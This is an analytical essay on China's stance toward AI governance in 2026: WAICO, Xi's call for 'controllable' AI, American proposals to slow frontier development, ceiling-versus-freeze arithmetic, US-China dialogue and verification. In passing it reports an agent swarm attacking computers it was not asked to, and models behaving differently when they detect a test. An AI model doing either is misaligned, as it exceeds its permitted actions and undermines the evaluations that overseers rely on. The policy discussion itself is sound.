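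Some important guests also praised WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in global AI. Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier proposal by Xi. He also told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but that remark supports the UN's own process at least as well. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) goes further and says the foreign leaders who spoke "echoed" Xi's initiatives, though this is the host government's summary of what they said.

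Costigan is more doubtful. She thinks offers of protection from exclusion appeal strongly to countries without frontier labs, which is most of the world. But China's claim to be a developing country becomes less convincing as its economic power grows, and she doubts that it would keep its promises of diversity and equality when they conflict with its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data, text in traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese models. It is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though Xi said AI should not damage the uniqueness of different cultures.

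The 38 members make up only about a fifth of the countries in the UN. Their signatures show that they want training and technology, or at least see no harm in asking, but not that they want China to negotiate on their behalf.

### What "controllable" means

In the official English version, Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS explains in the DigiChina forum that control can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, the last of which Xi meant when he called for "autonomously controllable" AI in April 2025.

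In Shanghai, Xi called for AI to be under "human" control, by which he seems also to have meant control over the AI systems themselves. Arcesati says this was his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. At a Politburo session in January, he had raised that danger only for future technologies in general.

Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Loke thinks this resembles the Western distinction between AI that pursues the wrong goals and people who misuse AI. Arcesati is less sure, because an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, treats human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. She says Western discussions of AI safety put more emphasis on the danger superintelligence could pose to humanity's survival.

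Regulators still seem to think mainly about information. Graylin's contacts close to them said that "safety" in practice means security and control of content, and described little work on chemical or biological misuse. Most labs treated safety as compliance with government rules and gave little priority to loss of control. Xi's language therefore goes further than Chinese practice.

### Conviction or a response to better models?

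Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to China's progress. When Chinese models lagged, she says, officials treated the dangers of the underlying models as distant and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, Beijing needs to discuss those dangers if it wants other countries to accept it as a leader and buy its products. She leaves open whether the shift will lead to action.

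Paul Triolo takes the speech more seriously and calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. He reports a leading safety researcher's joke that the remarks "could have been written by me", and describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that study AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a large system for testing models, and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic risks. But the Shanghai laboratory also builds models that compete with the ones it might test, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to companies' models before release.

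Lu's explanation doesn't rule out sincere concern about AI's risks. Officials had less to fear when China was further behind, because weak models can't do much harm. As Chinese models improve, officials have more reason to worry and also more to gain from looking responsible.

Decisions that require China to give something up would be better evidence of conviction than speeches. Schaefer expects China to test models more before release and to restrict what companies may publish. The commerce ministry's draft ban on exporting technology for malicious code could be a start. But Arcesati had already warned in July that such controls might reflect fear of losing valuable know-how to foreigners. A rule that let officials block a profitable model inside China because it was dangerous would be harder to attribute to that fear.

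Safety testing also uses chips, and several of the people Graylin met argued that American restrictions make AI less safe because labs short of compute are more likely to test less thoroughly. This is plausible, since a lab with too few chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one, though the argument also suits companies that want the restrictions lifted.

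## China's answer to calls for an AI slowdown, September 2026

Two months after Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI must stay under human control, the heads of three American AI companies called for slower development. Chinese officials and commentators had to judge whether a slowdown would protect China from dangerous AI or keep it in second place.

Xi and Donald Trump agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met in May 2026. In July, according to Fortune, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at once.

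### The American proposal

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers it had not been asked to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

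His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

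Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he didn't propose to stop training models. He thought coordination could provide the extra time without the United States losing its lead. Qi (2026) reported in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Amodei also wanted Washington to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation.

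Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), Altman asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Trump was not persuaded and wrote that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

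### The Foreign Ministry's reply

On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presented this as a response to the three executives, and Forlini took it to mean that Beijing had rejected a slowdown.

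In the Chinese version, Guo's phrase was 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". According to the business outlet Yicai, the reporter had asked about American companies' claims that China's AI threatens the United States, so Guo was probably objecting to the description of China as a threat rather than to the idea that AI is dangerous. In July, Xi himself had called for measures against loss of control of AI, so the ministry could hardly dismiss that danger as scaremongering.

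The next day, Bloomberg asked the ministry for its view of the proposed slowdown and of the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons (Guancha.cn). Guo said China had noted the American industry's remarks and that AI governance needed "true multilateralism" (Xinhua).

On December 8 a reporter asked Guo's colleague Mao Ning directly whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. She again did not answer yes or no. According to 环球时报, she said governments should promptly improve measures to prevent loss of control, and that China supported thorough discussion of AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums.

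That answer keeps China's options open without giving anything up. It also moves the discussion from two-country negotiations, in which China is the weaker party, to the UN, where it has much more support. But a UN process including nearly 200 countries would be slow, and Amodei was worried about the next 6–12 months.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 and met Trump on the 24th. The two countries agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The previous round was probably the talks that the two countries' trade teams had held a few days earlier, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

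The presidents also agreed to work together against the misuse of AI, according to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state weekly Beijing Review. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The published outcomes do not limit what either country may build or how fast.

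The two governments describe the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xinhua's report refers only to artificial intelligence. That fits the Chinese leadership's habit of avoiding terms for human-level AI and anything beyond it, and the two delegations may arrive with different ideas of what they are there to discuss.

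Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the U.S.-China AI talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

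### The argument in the Global Times

The Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought the two sides of the American debate disagreed less than it seemed, because executives who want to slow down and politicians who refuse to are both trying to keep the United States ahead of China.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and that American companies had grown nervous as they watched Chinese models improve. He predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying Americans assume that others would treat them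 the way Americans would treat others.

None of the three is an AI safety researcher, and they didn't discuss whether Amodei's technical worries were justified. Their suspicion is not unique to China. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". The American critic Karpf (2026) also noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

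Amodei's own words support part of the argument, since he wrote that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei would have democratic countries slow down only as far as they could without losing that lead. The proposal states this condition openly, so a Chinese reader doesn't have to guess at a hidden motive.

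The claim about timing is weaker. If a shrinking lead had prompted the call, Amodei should have lost interest once the lead grew again. By November the lead was growing, yet he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for legislation to limit the speed of progress. He could still have commercial reasons, since strict rules often suit the largest companies, but fear of Chinese models doesn't explain his persistence very well.

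If slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, almost nothing the United States does could count as evidence against the containment theory. A fairer test is whether a given slowdown would let China catch up.

### A ceiling or a freeze

An AI "slowdown" can mean either a ceiling or a freeze. A ceiling bars everyone from building AI beyond an agreed level, so the leader stops there and the follower can catch up. A freeze requires everyone to stop where they are, or to slow down in proportion, so the follower stays behind.

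A ceiling on AI capability lets China draw level with the United States only if it lasts longer than China's lag. If China is eight months behind and the ceiling lasts three months after the Americans reach it, China is still five months behind when it ends. If a freeze leaves chip controls in place, the United States keeps adding chips while model development is paused, so its advantage is larger when the freeze ends.

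Americans who worry that a slowdown would help China usually have a third arrangement in mind, in which only the United States slows down. Leavy (2026) called Amodei's plan "a gift to China" in the headline of a piece for the British site UnHerd. Whether he is right depends on the speed of both countries. Let *s* be the American speed during the slowdown and *v* the Chinese speed, both as a share of normal. For each month of its lead that the United States gives up, its researchers gain this many months for safety work:

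(1 − *s*) / (*v* − *s*)

Suppose American labs are eight months ahead, cut their speed in half, and are willing to let the lead shrink to two months. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, the slowdown can last a year, and American researchers gain six months, the same amount of lead they gave up. If tighter chip controls reduce the Chinese speed by a quarter, the slowdown can last two years, and American researchers gain a full year for the same loss of lead.

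This explains why Amodei supports both chip controls and a slowdown, a combination that Chinese commentators find contradictory. He thinks the controls make a slowdown feasible, but to someone in Beijing they mean that China gives up some of its own progress to provide some of the time America needs for safety work. Anthropic has said that limited compute keeps Chinese labs from catching up, so it can't easily claim that the controls would have little effect on the balance between the two countries.

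The calculation assumes that Chinese speed doesn't depend on American speed, which isn't quite right. Chinese labs learn a lot from American ones, so they would probably slow down too as the gap narrowed. On similar grounds, mtslive asked in *America First* whether the United States could set the pace of AI alone. If China can follow but not overtake, the United States doesn't need China's consent to slow down.

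These are the main proposals, with their likely effect if both countries complied:

| Proposal | Kind of limit | Effect on China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coordination among democracies | Slower progress, while the US lead is safe; chip controls stay | Shrinks, but not to zero |
| Amodei's "speed limit" agreed with China | The same maximum pace for both; chip controls stay | Stays or grows |
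| OpenAI's proposal of November 30 | A ceiling on ability that rises in stages | Closes if each stage lasts long enough |

Amodei's plan is therefore closer to a freeze with chip controls, and the Global Times experts are largely right about its effect. In November Amodei restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

The speed limits in his plan could still benefit China. They are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which could turn a lag of a few months into a gap that China can't close. If China mainly wants to avoid being left behind, it might gain more from the limits than the United States would, even without more chips.

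On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a ceiling. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit. This is more favourable to a follower, because the limit depends on what a model can do and not on where each developer started. But an American lab that reaches each limit first may also prove its safeguards first, and then go past the limit before Chinese labs reach it. Chip controls would matter too, because labs with more compute can test their models faster.

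Chinese officials don't seem to have responded to OpenAI's proposal. On December 8, Mao was asked about Amodei's view that the industry should not pause without a global agreement that includes China. The next day, responding to reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies stay ahead of China, she objected to countries seeking "absolute advantage and technological monopoly" (Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026)). A ceiling that China could also reach would answer that objection much better than a freeze.

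### Chinese proposals for cooperation

Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". This sets a condition for governance but does not reject it, and a ceiling could meet that condition. Xin also warned that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic coordination as AI advances.

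Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, had made a friendlier case in August in *Beyond the AI race* (2026). She listed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability as dangers that no country can manage alone. She wanted China and the United States to discuss safety standards, risk evaluation, crisis communication and ways to build confidence, but she didn't mention slowing down. China Watch, a think tank run by China Daily, first published the article, so it probably reflects what Beijing is comfortable saying to foreigners.

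In her August interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong was more specific about what the two countries could do:

- affirm that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- develop common ways to test whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or departs from human goals when it acts on its own;
- notify each other of serious accidents and technical failures;
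- agree not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities;
- work on compatible labels for AI-generated content.

Cai chose cross-border problems that the two countries can work on without revealing their most sensitive technology. She expects little cooperation soon on core model capability, training data, advanced chips or military uses, except for nuclear decisions.

The September agreement closely matches her list. It includes an incident channel, and Bessent's agenda adds the assessment of models before release. But any real slowdown, whether a ceiling or a freeze, has to limit core model capability, and Cai considers such limits unachievable for now. Cai and Xiao therefore support cooperation on safety but not the American proposals.

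Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed a statement of "red lines" through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed that no AI system should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won computer science's Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin, the scientist who put China only two to three months behind the United States. In October 2025, both signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

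Red lines of this sort set an upper limit that applies equally to whoever reaches it first, and they do not mention chips. The signatories do not speak for the government, but they show that a Chinese scientist can take the danger seriously without accepting a permanent American lead.

### When shared dangers matter more than rank

Even a freeze could be worth accepting if the alternative were bad enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing for superintelligence risks being overtaken, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. The paper is addressed mainly to Washington, but loss of control threatens everyone, since coming first or second makes little difference if nobody can control the most powerful systems.

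If losing control of AI would be 20 times as bad for China as lasting second place, a freeze is worth accepting when it lowers the chance of losing control by more than five percentage points. The ratio is invented, but it shows that the disagreement is about how likely loss of control is. Someone who puts the whole risk at 50% could easily accept a freeze, while someone who puts it at 2% never would. Many Chinese regulators and labs still think of safety mainly as content control, so their estimates are probably closer to the low end.

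China also has reason to doubt that its own restraint would reduce the risk much. The incidents that alarmed Amodei happened at American companies, which have the strongest models. If those companies slow down, most of the immediate danger recedes whatever China does. This argument weakens over time, because Chinese developers usually reach a similar level within months and often release the weights, which nobody can take back.

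The calculation also compares a freeze only with no agreement. A ceiling could provide much the same safety without fixing China in second place, so even a Chinese negotiator who took the danger very seriously would have good reason to hold out for a ceiling. Both governments risk bargaining over the terms for too long. Paraná describes the contest as a security dilemma, in which each country assumes its own restraint will let the other move ahead, so both accelerate even if neither wants to.

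### What verification would require

Different kinds of limits require different inspections. To enforce a ceiling on capability, inspectors would have to test each country's most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. American labs would probably reach the ceiling first, so China would need inspections at least as much as the United States would. Amodei's essay treats verification mostly as a problem of authoritarian governments that might cheat.

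His embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, could do this job inside American companies. But it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving a Chinese official employee-like access, or DeepSeek giving it to an American one. Each country could use its own evaluators and share only the results, or both could rely on an international body, such as the nuclear-style inspectorate that some participants in Shanghai favoured. China would probably have to give its own testers stronger legal rights to access companies' models first.

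Testing also has technical problems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at an October discussion that some models may behave differently when they detect a test (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a metric. It measures how well a model predicts text and is fairly simple to calculate, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it.

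Inspectors could count chips and training runs instead, since large data centers are hard to hide. But remote estimates are rough, and the top of the range for Huawei's site at Horinger is almost four times the bottom. Better algorithms also loosen any limit on compute over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of 36 times as much training after two years. To hold AI capabilities constant, negotiators would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level every year. They would also need to agree on how fast algorithms were improving at companies that keep their methods secret.

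James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the same event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Sheehan suggested that the two countries could begin technical exchanges without binding limits, for example by discussing how to build test environments that a model cannot escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and gradually share more.
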